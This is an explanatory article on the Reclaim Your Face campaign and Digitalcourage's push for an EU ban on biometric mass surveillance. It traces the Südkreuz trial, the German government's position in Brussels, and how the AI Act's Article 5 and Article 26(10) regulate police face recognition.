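# Digitalcourage and the Reclaim Your Face campaign for a ban on biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

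## The campaign, its demand for a complete ban, and its petition

Digitalcourage is an association in Bielefeld, Germany, that campaigns for privacy and digital rights. It started in 1987 as FoeBuD, an acronym that parodied the bureaucratic language of the state telephone monopoly, and took its current name in November 2012. It organises the German Big Brother Awards, negative prizes for companies, institutions and people who intrude on others' privacy. It is a member of European Digital Rights (EDRi), the umbrella organisation for digital rights groups in Europe.

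From 2020 to 2024 Digitalcourage took part in Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition that wanted the EU to ban "biometric mass surveillance". This was the campaign's own term for any untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data (measurements of a face, a voice, a way of walking) to watch people in public. It does not appear in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Twelve groups launched the campaign in November 2020 and soon had more than 5,000 signatures, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC.

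The coalition later grew to 76 organisations from 20 EU countries, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). Digitalcourage, the hacker association Chaos Computer Club and the Berlin group Digitale Gesellschaft led the German campaign, working with more than 16 other organisations and holding over 14 events. The coalition credits the three jointly, so Digitalcourage's own share is hard to separate. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* lists a €2,000 contribution from Digitalcourage in February 2021, the only listed contribution that did not come from EDRi. Digitalcourage had also been fighting face recognition since before the coalition existed.

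### How a camera identifies a passer-by

Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is, at a distance and without their active part, by comparing their face or other bodily features with a database. With faces it works roughly like this:

1. The police load photographs of the people they are looking for. Software turns each one into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
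2. A camera films a public place, and the software picks out every face in the picture.
3. It computes a template for each of those faces and measures how close it comes to each stored one.
4. If the similarity passes a threshold that the operator has set, the system reports a match.
5. An officer compares the two pictures and decides what to do.

Step three matters most for the political argument. The software has to measure a face before it can rule it out, so a search for one person involves everybody in view. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more strangers who happen to look like them.

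Identification differs from verification, in which a system checks one face against one claimed identity. Amnesty International's *Gesichtserkennung stoppen* gives the example of border control at Zurich airport, where a machine compares travellers with their passport photographs and does not necessarily need a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face is also verification. *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that phone unlocking is voluntary and happens on the device.

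The law also treats real-time and retrospective identification differently. In real-time identification, capture, comparison and result happen without significant delay, so officers can stop the person on the spot. Retrospective identification uses material recorded earlier. For example, investigators can run last month's footage of a demonstration through the same software without the people in it ever noticing.

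### The Südkreuz trial

Germany tested real-time facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station from August 2017 to July 2018. About 300 volunteers let the federal police add their photographs to a test database. They also carried Bluetooth transponders, which gave the police a second way to tell who had walked past the cameras.

Digitalcourage said that the transponders collected far more data than the police had told the volunteers, according to The Local's *Facial recognition cameras at Berlin station are tricking volunteers, activists claim* (2017). The devices could send an identification number up to 20 metres and record acceleration, temperature and tilt, from which someone might draw conclusions about the volunteers outside the test area. The Interior Ministry replied that the extra functions existed but were switched off.

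Three days after Digitalcourage made the charge, Interior Minister Thomas de Maizière visited the station, and protesters in masks and wigs rode the escalators past the cameras. DW's *Facial recognition divides German public* (2017) describes Paul Gerstenkorn of Digitalcourage holding up a smartphone on which the transponder's name appeared ten times. This proved that anyone nearby could detect the participants, though not that the devices were sending movement data, which the ministry had denied. But Germany's data protection commissioner, Andrea Vosshoff, also found that the police had not informed the volunteers sufficiently and called for a temporary halt. Digitalcourage wanted the experiment ended altogether, as EDRi's *Controversial testing of facial recognition software in Germany* (2017) records, but the police ran it to the end.

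Eireiner (2020) observed in *Imminent dystopia?* that the trial became a catalyst for media attention to automated surveillance. The Bundesregierung (federal government) reported the trial's official error figures in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), its answer to questions from Left party MPs. In the weeks that the police validated during the second half-year, the three systems on trial checked about 2,010,000 people and produced 6,760 false matches, a rate of 0.34 percent.

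The trial cameras captured an average of about 26,000 people a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.34 percent means about 87 false alarms daily. Suppose ten wanted people walk past on the same day and the software catches eight of them, in line with the hit rate of just over 80 percent in that phase. The police then receive 95 alerts, and roughly eleven out of twelve point to the wrong person because there are so many more innocent passers-by than wanted people. If the cameras covered all of the station's 106,000 daily users, the same rate would give more than 350 false alarms a day.

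Critics usually gave a higher number. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), the journal of a German association of computer professionals, put it at 600 false alarms a day. The Left MPs reached the same figure by applying the police report's first-phase rate of 0.67 percent to an assumed 90,000 passengers. But the government's raw counts for that phase were 4,397 false matches among about 930,000 people, which is a rate of 0.47 percent, or about 425 false alarms a day for the same number of passengers. It is unclear why the two rates differ.

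These rates all count an alarm if any one of the three systems raises it. A result more awkward for opponents of the technology comes from requiring all three to agree, which cut the false-match rate in the second phase to 0.00018 percent, or about one false alarm every three weeks at 26,000 people a day. The hit rate was then only about two thirds. So an operator willing to miss a third of the wanted people can nearly eliminate false alarms, at least under the conditions of the trial. Those conditions were favorable, because the reference pictures in the second phase came from the station's own cameras and the database held only a few hundred people. A larger watchlist would create more chances for a stranger to resemble someone on it.

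The government's main defence was that the system only raises an alarm and an officer decides, so a person misidentified by the software would suffer no further consequences. When the MPs asked how well officers had managed this check during the trial, the government replied that it had not been part of the test. DW reported that De Maizière's successor, Horst Seehofer, still declared that "broad implementation is now possible".

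### The Commission's draft and the coalition's demand

The fight moved to Brussels because the European Commission was preparing an EU-wide law on AI. Only the Commission can formally propose such a law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, each adopt their own version. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission, which both must approve. A campaign can therefore argue its case at several stages, but it can also lose earlier gains at a later stage.

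The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. Article 5, the list of prohibited uses, included real-time remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible spaces. The draft then allowed it for three purposes: searching for particular victims of crime, such as missing children; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding people suspected of offences on a long list of serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, in urgent cases afterwards. Retrospective identification stayed legal as a "high-risk" use with technical and documentation duties. The prohibition did not touch private companies or public bodies outside law enforcement. (The law as finally adopted still has exceptions for the police.)

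Reclaim Your Face had asked for much more three months earlier. Its petition called on the Commission to ban biometric identification and profiling in public or publicly accessible spaces, including online ones. The ban would apply to both state and private users and would cover trials. The petition did not distinguish between live and recorded images. The campaign also wanted the EU to stop funding research into such systems. The organisers acknowledged that EU data protection law already restricted the use of biometric data to what is strictly necessary, but said that it had broad exceptions and gave national governments too much discretion.

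The petition's short version is loosely worded. It targets "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses, and a defender of the draft could answer that a judge-approved search for one named terrorist is neither. The coalition's position is a complete ban only if scanning a crowd counts as indiscriminate, however short the watchlist. The petition's annex supports that reading, since it describes identification in public spaces as inherently disproportionate. Most of the later dispute over exceptions is about whether to accept that reading.

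### The argument for a complete ban

Digitalcourage gives some of its reasons in an undated German flyer against video surveillance, which refers readers to its Reclaim Your Face page. Other reasons come from the coalition and its German allies.

The first is the loss of anonymity. Someone filmed crossing a square normally remains a stranger to whoever is watching, because identifying them takes effort. Digitalcourage warns that face recognition lets an operator link a person's face and name to places. A German open letter published by AlgorithmWatch (2024) describes anonymity in public as a basic condition of free expression and democratic protest. The German government had argued in 2018 that the Südkreuz system only compared faces with a list and did not establish everyone's identity, and the police said they deleted all other pictures immediately. If so, a passer-by who is not on the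 list stays as anonymous as before. This argument holds for real-time searches with a short list and reliable deletion, but not for retrospective identification, where someone has kept the recording and can later check it against a new list.

Digitalcourage also argues that people who feel watched censor themselves to avoid standing out, and that even a dummy camera has this effect. It says it is proven that people use their rights less under surveillance, but its flyer names no study. If dummy cameras are enough, ordinary cameras already cause much of the self-censorship, and a ban on biometrics would leave them in place. The size of the effect on protest is also uncertain. In 2025 Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed the police to use face recognition on those who took part. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* presents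 this as the criminalisation of a whole group. Tens of thousands marched anyway. The turnout doesn't show how many people stayed at home, or how face recognition affects smaller protests with less press coverage, but it is evidence against any claim that the technology stops protest altogether.

The discrimination objection combines two complaints. Software may make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and the police may aim accurate software at groups they already distrust. Better training data and testing can reduce the first problem, so that problem alone supports quality standards more than a ban. Nobody outside the companies could judge whether the software at Südkreuz had this problem. When MPs asked about people with darker skin, the Bundesregierung answered that the volunteers had mirrored the station's passengers, without giving a breakdown, and that the algorithms were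 trade secrets. Greater accuracy would not solve the second problem. FIfF's *Europäische Bürgerinitiative für eine Zukunft ohne biometrische Massenüberwachung* (2021), a statement of support from the same computer professionals, mentions the Italian city of Como, where the authorities aimed biometric surveillance at refugees.

FIfF also points out that people cannot simply change their biometric data. They can replace a stolen password in a minute, but a leaked face template may stay useful to a thief for decades. This permanence is a reason to store biometric data carefully or not at all. It does not by itself justify a ban on identification in public, since governments already hold passport photographs and fingerprints, which are just as permanent, and few people conclude that passports should be abolished. It supports a ban only in combination with the fact that cameras, unlike fingerprint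 readers, can capture biometric data at a distance from anyone who walks by.

The last premise is that once a station has the cameras, the software and the connection to police databases, extending the search from terrorists to shoplifters takes a longer list and perhaps an amended law. De Maizière insisted in 2017 that the technology was for terrorists and serious offenders, not petty criminals. Within three years the Interior Ministry was planning to use it at 149 stations and airports. The plan is also the best counterexample to the premise, because ordinary politics stopped it without an EU ban. After protests by an alliance of German groups, Seehofer removed face recognition from the draft federal police law in January 2020. *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* (2020), a statement by the liberal FDP, welcomed the decision.

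A supporter of the ban would say that a minister can later restore what a minister has removed. This seems right, and it makes the equipment the strongest of the five reasons. Strict conditions could partly address the other four, but a later majority can loosen them. This risk also explains the choice of Brussels, because a national parliament cannot repeal an EU prohibition on its own, although it can ignore one. AlgorithmWatch considers Hungary's use of face recognition a breach of European law and has had to ask the Commission to act on it.

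### The petition

The coalition made its demand through a European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition. If an initiative gathers one million valid signatures and meets minimum numbers in at least seven member states, the Commission must meet the organisers and respond formally, but it need not propose a law. The European Commission (2021) registered the coalition's initiative on 7 January 2021, and collection opened on 17 February. Because of the pandemic, the Commission extended the usual twelve-month collection period to 1 August 2022.

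The petition ended with 78,092 signatures, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*. That is 7.8 percent of the one million it needed. Signing slowed early. Reclaim Your Face's counter showed 31,284 signatures on 28 February 2021, so 40 percent of the total came in the first eleven days. The count reached 70,864 by 2 May 2022 and grew by about 80 a day over the last three months.

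Almost 30,000 of the signatures, around 38 percent of the total, were German, though Germany had under 14 percent of the seats in the European Parliament. By that measure, the campaign that Digitalcourage helped to lead did far better than most. But the German signatures came to only about 44 percent of the country's minimum of 67,680, which is its number of MEPs (96) multiplied by the size of the Parliament (705).

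EU rules require Germans who sign the petition to enter their full name, postal address and date of birth. This probably made signatures harder to collect, because people who worry about surveillance may be the least willing to give these details. Reclaim Your Face explained on its website that it had no control over the requirement.

The coalition also refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, which uses personal data to select its audience. It relied on newsletters, shared posts, partner organisations and, once the pandemic allowed, paper forms in the street, for which it trained over 80 volunteers. According to Reclaim Your Face, only six of the 90 initiatives started up to then had reached a million signatures, and all six had used targeted advertising. The refusal was consistent with campaigning against profiling, but it is unclear whether it explains the result, because nobody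 counted how many of the 84 failed initiatives had also advertised. The coalition would also have needed almost thirteen times as many signatures to reach a million. The contributions it listed up to August 2021 add up to €46,786, which would have provided about five cents of advertising for each missing signature.

Despite the count, the coalition called its petition a success and quoted an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". As evidence, the coalition cites a series of events. In April 2021, days before the Commission published its draft, 61 MEPs from five political groups wrote to the Commission opposing biometric mass surveillance, according to Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!*. The draft then contained a partial ban. In June, the EU's data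 protection authorities called for a general ban. In October, the Parliament adopted a resolution against biometric mass surveillance by the police. Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* called the resolution a huge victory but noted that it was not legally binding. In May 2022, after the coalition had met MEPs and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations, both of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act publicly supported a ban.

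Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The petition's annex, written before signing opened, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor calling for a halt to automated recognition in public, so the campaign can hardly take credit for that office's opinion. The letters from MEPs and the negotiators' change of position are better evidence of its influence, because they followed direct contact or expressly backed the campaign. But they suggest that the influence came from lobbying by well-connected organisations, and the signatures look incidental. An open petition gave those organisations an occasion to write to politicians and something to put in a press release. Reclaim Your Face says that it used the petition to get as much attention as possible.

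The coalition lists two German successes. In May 2021, the city of Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would analyse the behaviour of passers-by, after the local Chaos Computer Club complained. The coalition's account of this does not mention Digitalcourage. In November 2021, the parties forming the new German government promised in their coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

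## The German government's promise and its position in Brussels

The Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) presented their coalition agreement on 24 November 2021, seven months after the Commission published its draft. They governed Germany under this agreement until their coalition broke up in November 2024. They wrote that "biometric recognition in public spaces" must be "ruled out under European law", in the translation given in Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition*. They also rejected comprehensive video surveillance and "the use of biometric recording for surveillance purposes", and promised to guarantee a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet.

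The campaign celebrated the same day. Reclaim Your Face's *SUCCESS! New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) describes the promises as the strongest in Europe so far and as echoing the campaign's core demands. Konstantin Macher of Digitalcourage called the news "an important milestone" and said he expected governments to reject practices that "treat every person as a potential criminal". Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, credited the campaign with getting its demand into the agreement, but added that "words must be backed up by actions now and bound by law".

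Marx's claim of credit is hard to test. The SPD's youth organisation, the Jusos, supported the campaign, which gave it a way to influence one of the governing parties. But the FDP had welcomed Seehofer's retreat on face recognition before Reclaim Your Face existed, so at least one of the three governing parties needed little persuading.

The promise mattered in Brussels because Germany is the EU's largest member state. Belgium and Slovakia already supported a ban, and Biometric Update, citing Politico, wrote that German support could rally other countries. Reclaim Your Face later cited the German position in an appeal to EU lawmakers, along with Italy's moratorium on public face recognition.

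In March 2022, Christian Meyer-Seitz, a senior official in the justice ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany would refrain from using AI for remote biometric identification, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). He explained that the draft allowed some uses, but only where a national law authorised them. Germany could therefore avoid the technology by not passing such a law. This was a smaller promise than the one in the coalition agreement, which concerned the whole EU.

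### The open letter and the comments of 8 November 2022

By autumn 2022, the national governments were close to agreeing on a common version of the AI Act. On 8 November, 24 organisations sent the German government an open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), asking it to keep its promise. heise online's *AI Regulation* lists Digitalcourage among them, along with AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty and the Chaos Computer Club.

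The signatories had four objections to the Council's latest draft:

1. The ban covered only real-time identification.
2. It applied only to law enforcement agencies and those acting on their behalf, so other authorities and private companies could still identify people in public.
3. It came with a list of exceptions that, in the signatories' view, largely undermined it.
4. A member state could escape the AI Act altogether by invoking national security.

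The point about private companies fits the coalition agreement well, because the three parties had not limited their promise to the police. National security was the hardest of the four points for any government to fix, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. The Council could have chosen narrower wording, but it could not have put the intelligence services under an EU ban.

The German government sent the Council written comments on the same day. It ruled out real-time identification but, according to the German news site Basic Thinking, which quotes the document, insisted that EU law must not exclude retrospective identification, for example when investigators evaluate evidence. The government was therefore trying to keep the gap for recorded footage that Digitalcourage and its allies were asking it to help close.

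The letter probably came too late to change this. Germany had already submitted detailed comments in October and repeated its points in November, according to Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023). The signatories do not seem to have known this, since the German version of their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), mentions the government's efforts to achieve a ban and asks it to speak up for one again.

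The German submissions covered many subjects besides face recognition, and on several of them Germany wanted a stricter law than most governments did. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use* lists German proposals to ban AI that replaces a judge in assessing whether someone will reoffend, the authorities' use of lie detectors and emotion recognition, and systems that monitor employees' performance. The trade union confederation DGB, in *Is the EU AI Regulation being rendered ineffective?* (2023), praised Germany's comments of 8 November because the government wanted member states to be free to adopt their own rules to protect workers.

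The government was much more lenient towards its own security agencies. It had lobbied to move public authorities' use of AI out of the regulation and into a separate law. AlgorithmWatch reported in December 2022 that the interior ministry was behind both this demand and the push for weaker limits on biometric identification. Its sources in government and parliament were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If true, it would explain why a justice ministry official had sounded so much stricter in March.

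### Germany's vote for the Council text

The member states' ambassadors approved the Council text on 18 November 2022. Germany voted in favour but still hoped for changes to some details, according to Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022). Ministers formally adopted the text as the Council's common position on 6 December.

The Council kept the ban on real-time identification by the police but added to the Commission's exceptions. As heise online reported, police, border and asylum authorities could also use the technology on a person who refused to identify themselves during a check or could not prove who they were. Prisons and border control areas no longer counted as public spaces, so the ban did not apply there. The Council also excluded national security, defence and the military from the AI Act. Retrospective identification remained legal.

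Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who supported the campaign, warned that the text would justify permanent face surveillance, because the police are looking for thousands of victims and suspects at any given time. The Council answered that the police could use the technology only where strictly necessary. That condition applies to each search and doesn't limit how many there are, whereas Breyer was concerned that the police would always have another person to search for.

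Germany attached a short statement to the minutes, which the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) reproduces. The government supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects" and referred to its comments of 8 November. It trusted that the coming negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission would take these into account. The statement does not mention biometrics, so readers would have needed the comments to learn that Germany wanted a stricter rule on live identification and wanted searches of recordings to stay legal.

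Germany could not have blocked the text alone. Blocking a law of this kind in the Council takes at least four countries that together have more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Germany, Belgium and Slovakia have about 22 percent, so they would have needed a partner roughly the size of Italy. A vote against the text would have been mainly a signal, but the open letter had asked for exactly that, and a yes vote with a footnote was a weak signal.

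For a few weeks after the vote, the government was still seen as a supporter of a general ban. In its report on the ministers' decision, heise online listed the German government among those who had called for one, alongside civil society groups and data protection authorities.

### Digitalcourage publishes the comments

Digitalcourage published the comments of 8 November on 9 January 2023 and accused the government of breaking the coalition agreement. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023), which also appeared in the newspaper *nd*, reported the accusation the next day. The news site netzpolitik.org, whose coverage is collected under *Remote Biometric Identification*, ran the story under a headline about the government working for more face recognition at EU level.

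That headline exaggerates. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's text banned retrospective identification, so Germany was defending what both texts already allowed. On real-time identification, Germany wanted less face recognition than the Council did. Euractiv, which had also obtained the German submissions, concluded that they put Germany much closer to the Parliament than to the other governments on biometrics.

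Both accounts are accurate. Germany was more cautious about biometric surveillance than the other governments, but it had given up half of what its own coalition agreement promised on the subject. Digitalcourage judged Germany against that agreement, which is the fairer standard for a promise to voters, though someone who read only its accusation could have missed that Germany still opposed live identification.

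### The case for searching recorded footage

The comments gave the evaluation of evidence as one example, and a concrete case soon arose in Berlin. After the violence there on New Year's Eve 2022, the police had pictures and videos of suspects they could not name. Investigators can compare such a face with a database at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which then held facial images of 3.6 million people. They can also use the software to link several offences to the same unknown person.

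In the strongest version of the government's case, software only speeds up the search for a name, because the crime has already been recorded and detectives will watch the footage anyway. On this view, nobody stops a passer-by on the spot because of a wrong match, and investigators have time to check an alibi before they approach a suspect. Parliament can require a court order for every search. Criminal procedure is also largely a national matter, and an EU ban would take the decision away from the Bundestag even for murder cases.

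This is persuasive when a detective sees a man throw a firework at an ambulance, cuts his face out of the video and compares it with the database, because the software doesn't need to measure anyone else in the crowd. But the German comments would also protect a search in which the police run a whole recording through the software and try to name everybody in it, including people who merely attended a demonstration.

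The difference also shows up in the number of errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search for one face among 3.6 million people then produces three or four false matches, which a detective can check in an afternoon. If the police compare 10,000 faces from a recording of a demonstration with the same database, they get about 36,000 false matches. They can avoid this by comparing the crowd with a list of ten suspects instead. Scanning the whole crowd this way would produce a false match only about one time in ten, but the software would still have measured all 10,000 people.

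Court control is a good answer to much of this, but it would have had to come from German law, because the Commission's draft required independent approval only for real-time searches. (The final law has its own rules for retrospective identification.)

Basic Thinking also pointed out that nobody knew exactly where "real time" ended. If a system stores its pictures for an hour before comparing them, the police cannot stop someone at the exit, but they still learn who was there, so the delay makes little difference to a person who worries about being identified at a protest.

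### Did the government break its promise?

Whether the promise covers later searches of recorded footage depends on what "in public spaces" refers to. If it refers to where the recognition happens, the promise covers a camera that identifies travellers in a station, but not a detective who searches the footage at a desk a month later. If it refers to where people were filmed, the promise covers both.

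The wording favours the broader reading. The three parties did not limit "recognition" to real-time use, although the term "real-time" had been in the Commission's draft for seven months. The right to anonymity also supports this reading, because people are not anonymous in public if the police can later identify them from a recording. Allied groups read the agreement this way too. In a March 2024 letter to members of the Bundestag, which the Humanistische Union published, they cited it in support of a national ban on both live and retrospective identification.

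The parties may not have meant their agreement to end police searches for unknown suspects in the BKA's database. The police were already making these searches when the parties wrote the agreement, and one would expect them to have mentioned an established method of investigation if they had wanted to end it. The right to anonymity cannot be absolute, because it would then rule out wanted posters. The passage against biometric recording helps the campaigners less than it first appears to, because it concerns recording "for surveillance purposes", and most people would not call identifying a suspect after a robbery surveillance.

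The phrase "under European law" weighs most against the government. The parties had promised to have the EU rule out recognition, and keeping an option open for national parliaments is close to the opposite of that. This is true even if Germany only wanted to keep the decision at home, where it might still adopt strict rules or pass no law at all, as Meyer-Seitz had suggested.

Digitalcourage's charge seems mostly right about recorded footage. The government could easily have avoided the charge by leaving retrospective identification out of its comments, since the drafts did not ban it anyway. The narrow reading of the promise would then have remained at least arguable. On live identification, the comments matched the agreement. But in the vote of 6 December, Germany accepted a longer list of exceptions than the one it had promised to remove, although it could not have won that vote.

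The publication had no visible effect on the government's position. Nine days later the SPD's parliamentary group announced its own twelve points on the AI Act in *KI-Verordnung* (SPD-Fraktion, 2023). According to netzpolitik.org, the group wanted to correct the government's course on AI at work and in migration, neither of which was the subject of Digitalcourage's complaint. In August 2023 the government told the Bundestag (2023) that its negotiating position was still based on the Council's common position, together with the improvements indicated in its statement to the minutes. Through that statement, the comments of 8 November remained part of German policy during the final negotiations with the Parliament.

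## The final Article 5 and the campaigners' verdict on it

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, which came close to the campaign's demand. It banned all real-time identification in public spaces, whether by the police, other public bodies or companies. It also banned retrospective identification, except that the police could search recordings to prosecute serious crimes with a court's approval, as Pingen (2023) explains in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*.

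MEPs passed the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The biometric bans had less support. The centre-right European People's Party tried to weaken them at the last minute, and the majorities in the separate votes ranged from 38 to 94, as EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) records. In the closest vote, twenty MEPs changing sides would have reversed the result. This may help explain why the Parliament's negotiators later conceded so much.

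The Parliament's talks with the governments ended on 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours. The Parliament accepted exceptions to the ban on live identification in cases involving certain victims, suspects and terrorist threats. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) describes these exceptions as narrower than the governments had wanted. The governments had also pushed for retrospective analysis of video, according to a negotiating paper published by Henning in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. The Parliament seemed to have won a concession on this, because the deal limited searches of recordings to people suspected of serious crimes.

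That limit disappeared within weeks, during supposedly technical discussions. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a press release from January 2024, blames pressure from the member states, reportedly led by France ahead of the Paris Olympics. France's role is hard to check, but the deletion can be confirmed in the final law, which has no serious-crime limit for recordings.

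Svenja Hahn, an FDP politician who negotiated for the Parliament's liberal group, protested that month that the police could search recordings without a court's approval, as Biometric Update reported in *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. She called the agreement on biometrics "unspeakable", according to Table.Media. Her party was then in Germany's government, but Germany still joined the other member states in approving the text on 2 February 2024. The Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46.

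### Three exceptions for live searches

Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. "Real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before they compare faces. But the law sets no maximum delay, and it is still unclear whether the ban applies if they wait an hour. Prisons, border controls and the internet do not count as publicly accessible spaces.

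The police can search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons. This covers fewer victims than the Commission's draft, which included potential victims of any crime, but more missing people, because the draft mentioned only children. An adult who has left their family may count as missing, and may not want to be found.

The police can also use the technology to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The draft required the threat of terrorism to be imminent too, but the final law requires only a "genuine and foreseeable" threat, according to *Article 5*, a reprint by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A government could plausibly describe terrorism as foreseeable for years at a time.

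The remaining purpose is to find or identify suspects. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, another reprint, sets out two tests. The offence must appear in Annex II of the Act, and its maximum sentence under national law must be at least four years. Annex II has 16 entries, among them terrorism, murder, rape and hostage-taking. The draft had used a list of 32 offences and a threshold of three years. EDRi had complained that this would allow cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. The shorter list drops fraud and corruption but keeps environmental crime, so a serious smuggling case might still qualify. It also keeps drug trafficking, for which the police in a large city will almost always have suspects.

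Before the police can search for anyone, they have to meet several conditions:

1. The country must have a law that allows live identification. The law can cover all three purposes or only some of them. Without it, the police cannot use the technology at all.
2. The police must assess how the system affects fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In urgent cases they can register it afterwards.
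3. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use and limit it to the time, place and people that are strictly necessary. In urgent cases the police can start at once but must apply within 24 hours. If the application fails, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
4. Officers cannot take a decision with adverse legal effects on the basis of the software's output alone.
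5. The police must notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI products of each use.

AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi, Amnesty and other groups, objects that the public cannot see the section of the database where police systems are registered. The Act also sets no maximum duration for a search, so a court could approve two weeks of scanning at a station for one suspect and another two weeks for the next. Whether that amounts to the permanent surveillance Breyer warned of in 2022 depends on how strictly national courts apply the word "necessary".

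### Weaker rules for recordings

Article 5 does not restrict searches of recorded footage. The Act treats them as a high-risk use, and Article 26(10), as adopted in 2024, sets conditions for the police. To search for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence, they need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. The Act requires that authority to be independent for live searches but not for searches of recorded footage, which the police can use for any criminal offence.

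The police do not need approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exempts searches that put a name to an unknown face, which are probably the most useful kind. Hahn's complaint was right about these searches but too sweeping overall, because the final text requires approval for some others.

Article 26(10) also forbids the police to search recordings "in an untargeted way, without any link to a criminal offence", a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. The comma makes it unclear whether this bans every untargeted search or only those without such a link. Under the second reading, if someone threw a bottle at a demonstration of 10,000 people, this clause would not stop the police from identifying everyone in the footage. Reclaim Your Face took that reading and warned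 that a vague connection to the "threat" of a crime could be enough. The same paragraph limits every use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, which should rule out identifying everyone else at the demonstration, but it would take a court to settle the point.

AlgorithmWatch and its partners argue that the Act sets a lower threshold than existing EU data protection law. This is a fair criticism of the new safeguard, but it doesn't mean the police have gained a new power, because Article 26(10) leaves in force the data protection rules for the police, which have their own test of strict necessity.

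Article 26(10) does not bind anyone yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by that date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring even these into line by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys another copy of an old, unchanged model in 2028 also has until then.

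The amendment did not postpone the ban on live identification, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

### A robbery suspect under both sets of rules

Suppose a man robs a kiosk at a German railway station and the kiosk's camera records his face. The police want the station's live cameras to raise an alarm if he comes back.

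If the robber carried a knife, the police may be able to search for him live, because "organised or armed robbery" is in Annex II and the German maximum sentence is well above four years. If he worked alone and used only his fists, a live search is illegal, even though German law punishes unarmed robbery with up to 15 years in prison. To search for the armed man, the police would still need both a German law that allows it and approval for, say, three days at this one station. If as many people passed the cameras as in the Südkreuz trial, the software would make about 78,000 face measurements in those three days to find him.

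The police then turn to last week's recordings. A full week of footage means about 182,000 measurements, more than twice as many as in the live search. It no longer matters whether he was armed, and the police could run the same search for a pickpocket. If they already know who he is and want to trace his movements through the station, they need approval within 48 hours, once Article 26(10) applies. If they don't know his name and compare the kiosk picture with the BKA's database, the Act doesn't require approval.

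There is more time to check a match in old footage than in a live search. This justifies stricter rules against mistakes in live searches, but not weaker protection for people whom the software correctly identifies in old footage.

### Scraping and national security

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV footage. EDRi cites the example of Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of such a database. The Commission's draft had no such ban. The Parliament added it, and it stayed in the final text without an exception for the police. Unlike the ban on live identification, it also applies to private companies. It is less clear how it applies to an agency that only searches a database someone else has built.

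The national security exemption is a much larger gap. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public authority or a company runs them. AlgorithmWatch and its partners warn that a government could use this exemption to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. They also argue that a blanket exemption contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, and that governments should have to justify each exception.

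The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption somewhat. If the police use a system to look for robbers as well as spies, the Act applies to the police work. But the groups point out that there are no clear national procedures for checking whether a threat a government invokes is genuine, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out when operations are secret.

### The four objections of November 2022

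The Parliament had largely met the objections that Digitalcourage and its allies raised in their open letter to the German government, but the final law meets none of them in full.
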